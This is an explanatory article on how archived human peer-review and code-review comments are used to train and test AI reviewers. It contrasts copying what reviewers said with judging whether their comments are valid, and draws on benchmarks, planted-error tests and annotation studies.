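# Using human reviewers' comments to train and audit AI reviewers

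## Review comments and AI reviewers

In peer review, researchers examine another researcher's scientific paper before a journal or conference agrees to publish it. Code review is similar: a developer reads a colleague's change to a program before it is added. In both cases the reviewer mainly produces written comments, such as that an experiment lacks a control or that a function fails on empty input. Millions of these comments are now public, and developers usually use them to train and test AI reviewers, which are systems built on a language model that read a paper or a code change and write comments on it. The tests measure how closely the system's comments agree with the human ones. Both uses assume that human comments are a guide to good reviewing, which is only partly true.

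### How a paper gets reviewed

Under the 2027 author guidelines for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, authors upload their papers by 16 September to OpenReview, a website that conferences use to manage reviewing. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. On 29 October the reviews appear on the site, where anyone can read them, and for the next two weeks the authors can post replies and upload a revised paper. The reviewers then confer in private with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers. Reviewers make recommendations, but the chairs make the decisions, which go out on 9 December. At a journal, an editor does the chair's job.

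Several people review each paper. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which cover submissions in language processing, the process is complete when a paper has three reviews and one meta-review, in which the person overseeing the reviewers summarizes the reviews and gives a verdict.

The form of a review is fairly standard. ICLR's guide for its 2026 reviewers asks for a summary of what the paper claims to contribute, its strong and weak points, a recommendation with one or two main reasons, supporting arguments, questions for the authors, and any further suggestions, which need not bear on the verdict. Only part of that text is criticism. An invented example of the critical part:

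> The new method beats the baseline by 0.4 points, but the authors report a single training run, so the gain could be noise. They should also compare against something more recent than a 2019 system.

### How a code change gets reviewed

On GitHub, the largest host of source code, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page that displays the lines to be removed and added and holds the discussion about them. GitHub's documentation explains who may do what. Anyone with read access to the project can comment, either on the change as a whole or on particular lines, and can suggest exact replacement code. A reviewer submits the review under one of three decisions: comment, approve or request changes. The project's administrators can make approval a condition of merging, that is, of adding the change to the project. A comment on a line might read (this one too is invented):

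> `load_config` returns `None` when the file is missing, and the next line calls `.get()` on the result. Please handle the missing file here.

A programmer can reply to a review comment in writing, but usually responds by changing the code. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) describes review as a series of rounds in which the programmer submits a version, reviewers comment on it, and the programmer submits a new one. After a few rounds, the project merges or discards the change.

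Authors have more say in code review than in scientific peer review. The author of a paper can argue and revise, but someone else judges the result. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pull request's author decides what to fix, and can often ignore comments they think are wrong or not worth the time.

### Review items, reference comments and AI reviewers

The invented paper review above makes two complaints, one about the single training run and one about the old baseline. They have to be separated before anyone can check whether a second reviewer noticed the same problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The study's unit was the review item, defined as one criticism of one aspect of the work. The researchers split the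 human reviews into items by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. The average human review yielded 8.8 items, and the longest 72.

Real review items are messier than invented ones. In one of the reviews that Kim and colleagues split into items, the reviewer of a paper on molecular simulation wanted the main text to include a comparison with Car-Parrinello molecular dynamics, an established technique, or at least mention it. In another item, the same reviewer asks which of several related methods the authors would recommend for a harder class of calculation, and says this could be an important application. That item suggests future work as much as it points out a fault in the paper.

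A reference comment is a human reviewer's comment kept to train a model or to compare with a model's output. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers developers score a system against. Reference comments are behavioural ground truth because they record what reviewers said, whether or not the reviewers were right.

AI reviewers are built in several ways. Kim and colleagues gave three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) access to each paper's text, figures, supplementary files and code, and asked for at most five items, each with quoted evidence. On the molecular simulation paper, one AI reviewer quoted the line of the paper's source code that solves a central equation and objected that it had no safeguard against a known numerical failure.

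*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline used by the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The pipeline examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All 22,977 papers in full review received one of these reviews, labelled as AI-written, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. The reviews included no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The chairs read them alongside the human reviews, and authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to them.

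AI code review is already routine. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, the company's Copilot reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. GitHub shows one comment warning that a program could keep retrying a request forever if the server refuses it without specifying a wait time.

### Why the comments come from public archives

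Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* that quantitative study of reviews had mostly been left to the few people with access to a venue's files, such as journal editors and program chairs. Public access has grown gradually. The NIPS conference, now NeurIPS, began attaching anonymous reviews to its accepted papers in 2013. ICLR also keeps the reviews of rejected papers on OpenReview. *Nature Communications* has offered to publish its reviews since 2016 and has done so for all direct submissions since 2022. *Nature* automatically publishes reviewer reports and authors' responses for accepted papers submitted from 16 June 2025, according to Springer Nature's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). Archives of accepted papers lack the reviews that led to rejections, which is one reason so much of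 the research relies on ICLR.

Code review in open-source projects was open from the start. Li and colleagues chose GitHub because it lets contributors make everything public: the exact change, the comments, and who wrote them and when. A program can download all of it.

Archived comments also cost the researcher nothing, whereas collecting new ratings takes a lot of experts' time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items, or about nine and a half minutes per item. The people who wrote the archived comments were often experts with a reason to read closely. Each comment is also attached to the paper or code it discusses, so the two form a ready-made pair of input and desired output.

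Each review must be paired with the version of the paper that the reviewer read. Authors revise after review, so the published paper may no longer contain a flaw that the reviewer criticized. Kim and colleagues accepted only papers whose pre-review manuscript was also public. Researchers also need permission to redistribute the texts, which public access does not always grant. In *NLPeer*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) identified the shortage of clearly licensed data as an obstacle to the whole field and assembled more than 5,000 papers and 11,000 reviews from five venues to ease it. Li and colleagues excluded software projects that did not explicitly allow redistribution.

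### From PeerRead to the systems of 2026

In 2018, Kang and colleagues released PeerRead, the first public dataset of scientific reviews for research. It held 14,700 paper drafts and 10,700 reviews of about 3,000 of those papers. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. The classifiers were correct for 65.3% of ICLR submissions, compared with 57.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Kang and colleagues also mentioned that the data might one day support the challenge of generating a review from a paper.

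Software engineering researchers began with code repair and then moved to writing review comments. In *Towards Automating Code Review Activities*, Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) mined GitHub and Gerrit, another code-review platform, for 17,194 triplets of submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code. Given the submitted code without the comment, their model reproduced the revision in 3% of cases with one attempt and 16% with ten. In *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) used almost 168,000 triplets and added the task of writing the comment itself "as a reviewer would do". *AUGER* (2022) pursued the same task with comments from 11 Java projects.

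Li and colleagues built the largest collection of that period for their model CodeReviewer, with about 2.5 million commented code changes from 1,161 projects in nine programming languages. On BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, CodeReviewer's comments scored 5.32 out of 100 against the human ones. The score was low partly because BLEU gives little credit for making the same point in different words. In one case, a human wrote that the code should return an empty list instead of null, and the model wrote "return empty list instead?"

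These models are obsolete and their scores are no guide to current systems, but researchers have kept using their data for longer. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 studies from 2015 to 2025. Of the 44 that used large language models, 13 had reused a dataset from another study, in several cases one derived from a CodeReviewer-style collection. Any flaws in the 2022 comments could therefore still affect a system trained or tested on them years later.

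*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the change in paper reviewing to about 2023, when models became able to take in a whole manuscript and return a credible review. Developers then used archived reviews as training data. OpenReviewer, for example, is a fairly small language model further trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Other developers divided the job among several cooperating models, or used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. By 2026, AI reviewers were working on live submissions at venues such as AAAI, and in software, Zhang and colleagues could track 25 competing tools across more than 4.1 million merged pull requests.

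### The trouble with treating comments as answers

Suppose the authors in the invented example did train their model five times and gave the spread of results in an appendix. The reviewer's first complaint would then be false. This could easily happen, because ICLR tells authors that reviewers need not read appendices. Yet the complaint goes into the archive in the same form as a true one, and a model trained on it learns to make it. The comment shows that a reviewer made the complaint, but not that it was correct or worth raising. In Kim and colleagues' study, even the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored only 48.2% on a composite of correctness, significance and evidence.

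It is hard to tell from a review's text alone how much each comment matters. ICLR's guide reprints an example of a good review, which leans towards rejection. The reviewer objects that most of the results are not statistically significant, then separately lists points that did not affect the score, including that "update law" is an odd term. Many reviewers do not mark their minor points this way, and once someone has split a review into separate comments, a fatal flaw counts the same as a quibble about wording.

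Reviewers also leave things out of their comments. Kang and colleagues tried to infer from the text of nine reviews how the reviewers had scored each aspect of the paper, but could do so for only about half of the scores, because the reviewers had not discussed the rest. They thought this unsurprising, since reviewers concentrate on the main strengths and weaknesses rather than trying to cover everything. Zhang and colleagues report that even when experts went over the same 50 pull requests several times, each pass turned up real problems the previous one had missed, with no sign of the list nearing completion. An AI reviewer that raises a point missing from the reference comments may be wrong, or it may have found a real problem that the reviewers missed.

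To train a model to predict which changes need attention, Li and colleagues treated every change with a comment in their dataset as suspect and labelled the others "correct". But a reviewer may not comment on a change because it is sound, because they skimmed it, or because they had spent their time on another file. A model trained on those labels learns where reviewers tend to comment, which overlaps with, but is not the same as, where the code is faulty.

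Review comments also depend on which reviewers were assigned. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. As Kim and colleagues recount, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. A model trained on only one committee's reviews would have learned that committee's judgments as the correct ones.

How much this matters depends on what the comments are for. A developer who wants to forecast what reviewers will write (the descriptive target) needs both the mistaken comments and the sound ones. But if the goal is the comments that ought to be written, by some stated standard (the normative target), the developer has to find out which comments are sound.

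## Choosing between copying reviewers and meeting a standard

Authors about to submit a paper might want an AI reviewer to forecast the reviewers' complaints so they can prepare their replies. They might also want to know what is wrong with the paper. The forecast is descriptive, so it should include the reviewers' mistakes, whereas the advice is normative and should identify the paper's actual flaws.

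The descriptive target also suits people who simulate or study reviewing. In a simulation called AgentReview, language models play reviewers and decision-makers. Researchers can change how the reviewers behave and see how the decisions change. *CABAL* (2026) extends the idea to collusion among reviewers over which papers they ask to review. Both simulations need reviewers that make mistakes. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions with reviews by three language models. The models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews more often criticized the amount of computing required. This comparison doesn't require knowing which criticisms were right.

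Catching errors before publication, finding bugs before a merge and advising authors all require the normative target, which in turn requires a standard. For example, the scientists who rated comments for Kim and colleagues counted a criticism as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly, and as significant if fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper. The maintainers of medical software might set a different standard and only want to hear about faults that could harm a patient.

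### Two questions about every comment

For any possible comment on a paper, we can ask whether a human reviewer raised it and whether it is valid and important, but answering one question doesn't answer the other.

Suppose three reviewers read an invented paper about a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The authors trained and tested it on X-rays from a single hospital, and write that it will work in any hospital. Here are five possible comments:

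- One hospital: the data cannot support a claim about all hospitals. Reviewers 1 and 3 point this out, and they are right.
- Missed cases: reviewer 2 complains that the authors do not report how many cases of pneumonia the program misses. The figure is in a table in the appendix.
- Colours: reviewer 3 dislikes the colours in one of the graphs. They are garish but perfectly readable.
- Shared patients: some patients had several X-rays, with one in the training data and another in the test data. The program may have learned to recognise those patients instead of the disease, which would inflate its test results. No reviewer notices.
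- CT scans: the authors did not test the program on CT scans. No reviewer objects to this, and the paper makes no claim about CT scans.

| | Valid and important | Wrong or unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer raised it | One hospital | Missed cases, colours |
| No human reviewer raised it | Shared patients | CT scans |

The good comments are those in the top row under the descriptive target and those in the left-hand column under the normative target. The one-hospital comment is good under both targets and the CT comment is bad under both, but the other three are good under only one. The complaint about missed cases is a useful forecast because authors who expect it can move the table into the main text before submitting. As advice it is false, since the paper already includes the figure. The shared-patients comment is a wrong forecast for these reviewers, but it is probably the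 most valuable thing anyone could tell the authors.

One AI reviewer might make the three comments in the top row. It would have perfect coverage, meaning that it makes every point the humans made, and perfect precision against the reference, meaning that every point it makes has a human counterpart. But it would find only one of the two valid problems, and its other two comments would waste the authors' time. A second AI reviewer might raise only the single hospital and the shared patients. It would find both valid problems, but its coverage would be one in three and its precision against the reference one in two. A developer who wanted a system to advise authors would choose the wrong one by counting matches.

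The top row also depends on who the reviewers were. A different three might have spotted the shared patients. Recording how many reviewers read the paper and how many raised each point therefore helps with forecasting, since a complaint from two out of three is more likely to recur than a complaint from one.

### Recording the answers separately

A developer can give every comment two fields, "raised" and "valid", and never fill in one from the other. The archive of reviews is the source for "raised", but "valid" needs separate evidence, such as an expert's judgement or a failing software test, and should be marked "unknown" until someone has checked.

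In Kim and colleagues' study, 81.8% of the AI reviewers' comments that no human had made were correct, compared with 84.4% of those with a human counterpart. Marking a comment incorrect just because no human had made it would usually have been a mistake there.

In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) describe a system that generates hundreds of concerns about a draft and compares them with the paper's ICLR reviews. They report agreement with those reviews as one result and treat the validity of the remaining concerns as a separate question. One concern was that the researchers had used different methods to extract answers from reasoning models and from other models, which might have affected the comparison. Another, about a different paper, was that a mathematical guarantee that holds only in the limit of many steps might not support a method meant to run in a few. No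 reviewer had raised either concern. Both sound plausible, but experts had not finished judging such concerns, so for now they count as "unknown".

The same gap appears in code review. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made 1,290 comments on code changes, and 1,189 of them matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Two of the researchers inspected 292 of the unmatched comments to see whether they were meaningful. Checking a sample is a sensible compromise when there are too many comments to judge them all.

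It also helps to record which standard a judge applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that people who label data usually don't record the guideline behind each label, and proposes that they should. If a judge records that the complaint about colours is valid because the guidelines include presentation, a developer who cares only about scientific errors can find that entry and drop it.

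All this is easier if the developer names the target before choosing any data or measure:

| Purpose | Target | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast reviewers' complaints | Descriptive | All the reviewers' comments, right or wrong | Matches with human comments |
| Simulate a panel | Descriptive | Complete sets of reviews, scores and decisions | Resemblance to real panels |
| Study how AI and human reviewers differ | Descriptive | Both kinds of review for the same papers or code | Differences in topics and scores |
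| Catch errors | Normative | Papers or code with known errors | Share of errors found, and number of false complaints |
| Advise authors | Normative | Comments that experts have judged by a stated standard | Share of comments that are valid and important, and valid points missed |

### A gold standard for the wrong purpose

Researchers can confuse copying reviewers with meeting a standard, even when they know that reviewers are fallible. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) tested an AI reviewer on 20 of Wu's own past computer-architecture submissions. Ten simulated reviewers with different specialities wrote about 94 comments per paper, and a language model compared these with the original human reviewers' comments. On average, it found at least a partial match for 85% of the human comments.

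Wu's aim was to help authors improve their drafts, which is a normative purpose. But Wu treats the human reviews as "the gold standard, even though it is itself subjective and varies across reviewers", so an AI comment with no human counterpart counts as a "false alarm". When Wu went from four simulated reviewers to ten, coverage rose from 72% to 85% and false alarms rose from 9 to 29 per paper. Wu concludes that a larger panel gives better coverage but more "non-issues". Later, Wu grants that many of the extra comments may be valid concerns that the human reviewers never wrote down. If so, the larger panel did better than these figures suggest, but finding out would require judging the comments themselves.

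The false-alarm label could also make AI reviewers worse. Wu's tool has an optional step, not used in the study, that traces each false alarm to a simulated reviewer and proposes changes to prevent it. On the X-ray paper, it could propose changing the one simulated reviewer that had noticed the shared patients. Training can do similar harm. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) warns that AI reviewers trained on human reviews as ground truth inherit human subjectivity and occasional errors.

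The 85% is still a good answer to a descriptive question. Authors who had run the tool before submitting would have anticipated most of the complaints.

### What reviewers know that a rubric leaves out

There is still a serious case for treating human comments as a standard, because specialists know what their field expects, and much of that is not in any written list of criteria. When Kim and colleagues sorted 260 remarks by their experts about the weaknesses of AI reviewers, the most common complaint (54 remarks) was that the AI reviewer did not know the norms of the field.

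In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory where the physicists did the work, keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. Under a checklist with the question "Could an outsider reproduce this?", the objection would have been valid.

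Human code reviewers also draw on their knowledge of the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. About a quarter of the human comments (24.6%) concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. The AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting. In 109 of the 139 cases where humans and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the humans caught a concern that the AI had missed. A program can easily check formatting, but a reviewer has to know the project to see that a rule is missing or unjustified.

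One could try to write all this knowledge down in a rubric (a written set of criteria), but rubrics have gaps too. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) looks at cases where each of two answers is better on some criteria and the rubric does not specify which criteria matter more. AI judges (language models that do the grading) often picked a winner anyway. Those without step-by-step reasoning chose the answer that met more criteria, although the rubric contained no such rule. A rubric for review comments could easily have the same gap. It might include importance and evidence as criteria without specifying whether a serious concern with little evidence is better than a minor one with strong evidence.

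These are good reasons to have experts decide which comments are valid, but weaker reasons to accept everything in the archive, which includes both specialists' objections and complaints from reviewers who missed the appendix. Kim and colleagues' experts used their knowledge of the field to judge each comment separately, and could reject the bad ones. A field's norms may also be poor. If physicists never object when analysis details are left unpublished, a model trained on their comments will not flag the omission either. Someone who thinks physicists should publish more of these details would need a different standard.

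### How the question changes the answer

People have to judge what counts as "valid", and their answers depend on how they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with 3,373 online workers and four made-up sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each set banned anything with at least one of three features. The pet code, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

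For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people label each one under each condition. In the "descriptive" condition, people said only whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers then worked out whether the item broke the rule. In the "normative" condition, people read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, though logically the results should have been the same. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. A gap remained even when workers in the descriptive condition knew the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

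The gap also appeared in models trained on the descriptive labels, which predicted people's direct judgements less accurately and reported violations too readily. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. On the forum comments, training a small model on normative instead of descriptive labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by only 2.1%.

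The size of the gap may not carry over to peer review, because the workers were not experts and the researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. But a developer might be tempted to use the shortcut that failed here, asking an expert "Is it true that the paper lacks these details?" and counting every yes as a valid criticism. That gives the wrong answer for the particle-physics paper. It is safer to ask the expert directly whether the criticism is valid.

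Judges need detailed guidance to apply the same standard, even when the question is direct. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

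| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The short definition of hate speech did not improve agreement. If review comments are like hate speech in this respect, judges who are told only that a comment should be "important" will each use their own idea of importance. High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines could still be bad.

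A descriptive target concerns facts about reviewers, namely what they write, but both papers use the word "descriptive" differently. For Balagopalan and colleagues, a descriptive label states a fact about the object being labeled, such as a dog's size. Review comments are closer to what Balagopalan and colleagues call normative labels, because the reviewer was already judging the paper.

Röttger and colleagues call labelling descriptive when it surveys people's own beliefs. This is closer to copying reviewers, but their annotators gave an answer on every post, whereas a reviewer who doesn't mention the shared patients hasn't necessarily judged them unimportant. In the opposite approach, which they call prescriptive, someone chooses a standard and writes it down, and the annotators apply it. This resembles the normative target. They advise choosing between the two according to what the data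 are for, because data collected without making that choice neither show the range of opinion properly nor follow one rule. Archived reviews have much the same problem, because conferences give reviewers instructions but leave a great deal to their taste.

### Planting errors instead of imitating reviews

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by deliberately inserting errors into papers. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI reviewers by the errors they detect, whereas earlier work mostly measured how closely they resembled human reviewers.

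At first the researchers had a language model rewrite random passages to contradict the rest of the paper. Some changes affected a central claim and others a trivial detail, which made them hard to compare. So they had a model first map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The main claims are at distance 0, and every other statement's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. The researchers then altered one statement at each distance, using a separate copy of the paper for each change. This produced 1,164 contradictions from 257 conference papers. An AI judge uses the original passage, the altered passage and the review to decide whether the review identifies the problem. The researchers know where each error is because they inserted it, so the test doesn't depend on what human reviewers noticed.

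Teo and colleagues' system, which goes through the paper in three passes, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. Part of the gain came from the underlying model, since one of the older systems also improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same model. All the systems caught fewer contradictions further from the main claims. Teo and colleagues take this as a sign that distance is a good measure of severity. However, authors tend to repeat their main claims, which could also make contradictions there easier to spot.

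Which system is best depends on the goal. AgentReview, one of the older systems tested, simulates a review panel. Its reviews were the most similar to human ones, both in wording and in how their criticisms were distributed. That is a success for a simulation, but AgentReview was not the best at finding errors.

Planted contradictions differ somewhat from real mistakes. People who checked 50 of them found that 34% did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text, which might make them easier to detect. Teo and colleagues also tested their system on real errors, using papers that their authors had withdrawn with an explanation. It raised a problem similar to the stated one in only 26% of cases, and the next best system, AgentReview, did so in 18%. Some of the drop from the results on planted contradictions may be because most of these papers were in mathematics and physics and some of the explanations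 were vague.

A contradiction is also only one kind of flaw. The X-ray paper could be entirely consistent and still have the same patients in both sets of data. The detection score doesn't measure how many wrong complaints a review contains, either. The only evidence on that is a small user study, in which authors agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they responded to.

Teo and colleagues still compared their system's scores with those of human reviewers, reasoning that a complete divergence from human judgement would be a problem. The correlations at three conferences were between 0.43 and 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. A very low correlation would have been a good reason to investigate, but given how much the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, it would not have shown whether the AI reviewer or the humans had misjudged the papers.

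## Collecting comments and measuring their faults

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so most developers still start from comments that real reviewers wrote. They have to split an archive of free-form reviews into separate comments, attach each comment to the document the reviewer read, and then measure how much the resulting list leaves out and how much of it is wrong. *CoCoReviewBench* did all of this for 3,900 papers submitted to ICLR (2017 to 2025) and NeurIPS (2021 to 2024).

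### Whose comments get in

A model can learn only the reviewing habits of the venues it is trained on, so one trained on ICLR and NeurIPS reviews learns little about how chemists or historians review. Reviews of rejected papers are also harder to get than reviews of accepted ones. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, NeurIPS published the reviews of every accepted paper in 2021, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors opted in. Authors who opt in may not be typical, as some may do it because they think the reviewers got their paper wrong.

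CoCoReviewBench sampled 300 papers from each year of each conference, spread evenly over four bands of reviewer scores, so very weak and very strong papers are more common than among all submissions. Each paper also needed at least three reviewers, and its authors had to have answered at least 75% of the reviews. This requirement probably excludes many papers whose authors gave up after a bad first round of reviews. Error rates measured on this sample could therefore differ from those for a whole conference.

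People who collect code reviews filter them in similar ways. For *AACR-Bench*, a test set for AI code reviewers, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) narrowed 12,715 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages to 200. They dropped changes of more than 1,000 lines, because reviewers can't read those effectively, and kept only pull requests with at least two comments on particular lines, one of which had led to a change in the code. This leaves plenty of comments per pull request, but it also removes changes that reviewers approved without comment. Some of those changes were sound, and a good AI reviewer should say little about them.

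Dycke and colleagues worked on the licensing problems of collecting reviews. Reviewers and authors own different texts, so a collector should note the licences of the review and the paper separately. Reviews can also expose people who expected privacy. When NeurIPS ran an experiment on its own reviewing in 2021, only the program chairs, the workflow manager and the OpenReview staff could see the full data. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran an earlier version, published a graph of papers' scores, but added random noise to every point and left off the scale so that nobody could work out how a particular paper had scored.

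### Finding the version the reviewer read

Authors revise their papers after review, so a complaint that led to a correction can look false beside the published version. CoCoReviewBench therefore used OpenReview's timestamps to find a PDF older than the reviews. Where there was none, it used an arXiv preprint posted no more than nine months before the reviews came out, though this may still differ from the version the reviewers read. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which depends on checking reviewers' statements against the paper, left out ICLR 2024 and 2025 because the submitted drafts were not public. Outside machine learning, the journal PeerJ publishes initial manuscripts with their first-round reviews, including in psychology and the social sciences.

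A pull request can go through many versions in a few days. *AACR-Bench* uses the version that drew the most line comments. This method is simple, but it leaves out problems that reviewers raised in other rounds.

### Splitting, labelling and merging

CoCoReviewBench first split each review at line breaks and at words such as "However" and "Furthermore". A language model then grouped the sentences that belonged to the same criticism and matched them with the part of the authors' reply that answered it. The benchmark calls the resulting review items atomic opinions. Next, a model assigned each item to one of 23 topics. An item that seemed to fit several topics probably combined two criticisms, so CoCoReviewBench split it and labelled the pieces again.

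The 23 topics fall under five headings: quality, clarity, significance, originality and policy. They include experimental design, comparisons with earlier work, mathematical notation and plagiarism. GPT-5 drafted several versions of the list from conference guidelines, and the team chose the version under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often labelled real comments the same way. This makes the labels repeatable, though two models can agree on a way of dividing the topics that a specialist would find odd. PhD students in machine learning later checked the labels for 50 papers and found the topics entirely correct for about 85% of the reviews, weighted by length.

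Instructions to the labelling model can distort the counts. The prompt in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) forbids the label "Other" if a weakness has even a 1% connection to one of the listed topics. Few weaknesses end up under "Other" as a result, but some of the labels will be very loose. The same prompt usefully requires the model to copy the exact words that express each weakness, so a later user can go back to what the reviewer wrote and apply a different list of topics.

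Several reviewers may make the same point, so CoCoReviewBench used a model to group the items about the same issue within each topic. This reduced 134,800 items to 115,900 clusters, and the PhD students judged 93% of the grouping correct. The longest correct item in each cluster became the reference comment. Merging stops a complaint made by three reviewers from counting three times in a test. It also hides how many reviewers made the complaint, so each cluster should keep a list of its members.

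### Comments that a language model wrote

Some reviewers use language models, so some of the comments labelled as human in recent archives were written by a model. Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues point out in *PeerPrism* that a review's ideas and its wording can come from different sources. They collected 674 human reviews of 160 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Six language models then rewrote the reviews, expanded them, blended them with AI reviews, or extracted the criticisms and put them in new words. The models also reviewed the papers from scratch. The full collection has 20,690 reviews of known origin.

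When a reviewer has a model polish rough notes, the criticisms are still the reviewer's own, so the review belongs in a record of what human reviewers object to, but not in a record of how they write. If the model read the paper and came up with the criticisms, the review doesn't belong in a record of human judgement. Someone forecasting what reviews authors will receive should still keep it, since authors now receive such reviews.

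These cases are hard to tell apart. Sadeghian and colleagues tried seven detectors on the easiest task, separating untouched human reviews from fully AI-written ones. The best was right about 90% of the time and the worst about 25%. The detectors often contradicted each other on human criticisms in AI wording. Li, Duarte and Li (2026) trained a detector, *PEERREVEAL*, to distinguish human-written, AI-rewritten and AI-generated reviews. On a deliberately difficult test it reached a macro-F1 of 82.4%, where 100% would mean no missed or mistaken labels in any of the three groups. That is considerably better than earlier detectors, but a developer who deleted every review it flagged would still lose some human ones.

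A review's date is a cruder but more dependable guide to whether a person wrote it. Sadeghian and colleagues note that reviews from 2021 and 2022 predate the wide use of ChatGPT. A developer who needs purely human comments can exclude later reviews and accept that the papers will be old, or keep the later comments and label them as possibly model-assisted. For a normative target, the origin of a comment matters less, because a model's complaint about the shared patients would be as valid as a person's. However, if a model wrote some of the reference comments, an AI reviewer built on the same model may score well because it produces similar comments.

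### How much reviewers leave out

On average, a single reviewer in *CoCoReviewBench* comments on 5.10 of the 23 topics. A paper's reviewers together cover an average of 9.23, which is 81% more but only 40% of the list.

The 40% makes reviewers look worse than they are, because nobody should cover all 23 topics. The list includes plagiarism, breaches of anonymity and negative results, which most papers give a reviewer no reason to mention. In another way the figure makes reviewers look better than they are, since a single remark is enough to cover a topic. For the X-ray paper, the complaint about using one hospital counts as covering experimental design, even though nobody noticed that the same patients were in both sets of data. The topic counts are good evidence that reviewers concentrate on a few matters and that different reviewers choose different ones, but they don't show how many real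 problems all the reviewers missed.

### Using disputes to find wrong comments

CoCoReviewBench identified wrong comments by looking for disputes. A language model checked whether reviewers contradicted each other about the same issue and whether the paper's authors explicitly rejected a criticism. When it found a conflict, a model read the meta-review to decide who was right, and the team removed from the references any comment the model judged wrong. The idea is that area chairs and authors know the subject better than a language model, so the model only has to work out what they concluded.

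| | Dispute with authors | Dispute between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one comment flagged as wrong | 75.72% | 22.13% |
| Reviews with at least one comment flagged as wrong | 36.76% | 7.63% |

These figures depend heavily on the unit being counted. After the team removed the wrong comments, 108,600 of the 115,900 clusters still supplied a reference comment, so only about 6% of clusters dropped out.

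These figures are consistent because a review in this collection has between nine and ten items. If each item had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, about 45% of reviews would contain at least one wrong item (1 − 0.94^9.6 ≈ 0.45). The actual share is between 37% and 44%, depending on how often both kinds of dispute occur in the same review. A developer who discarded every review with a flagged comment would lose more than a third of the reviews to remove a small fraction of the criticisms. The 6% is only approximately the share of wrong items, because a cluster survives if one reviewer in it was wrong and another was right.

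Two reviewers can only contradict each other if they discuss the same issue, and most clusters contain a single item, so the low figure for disputes between reviewers doesn't mean that they mostly agree. In over 13% of the papers, the highest and lowest overall scores were at least four points apart.

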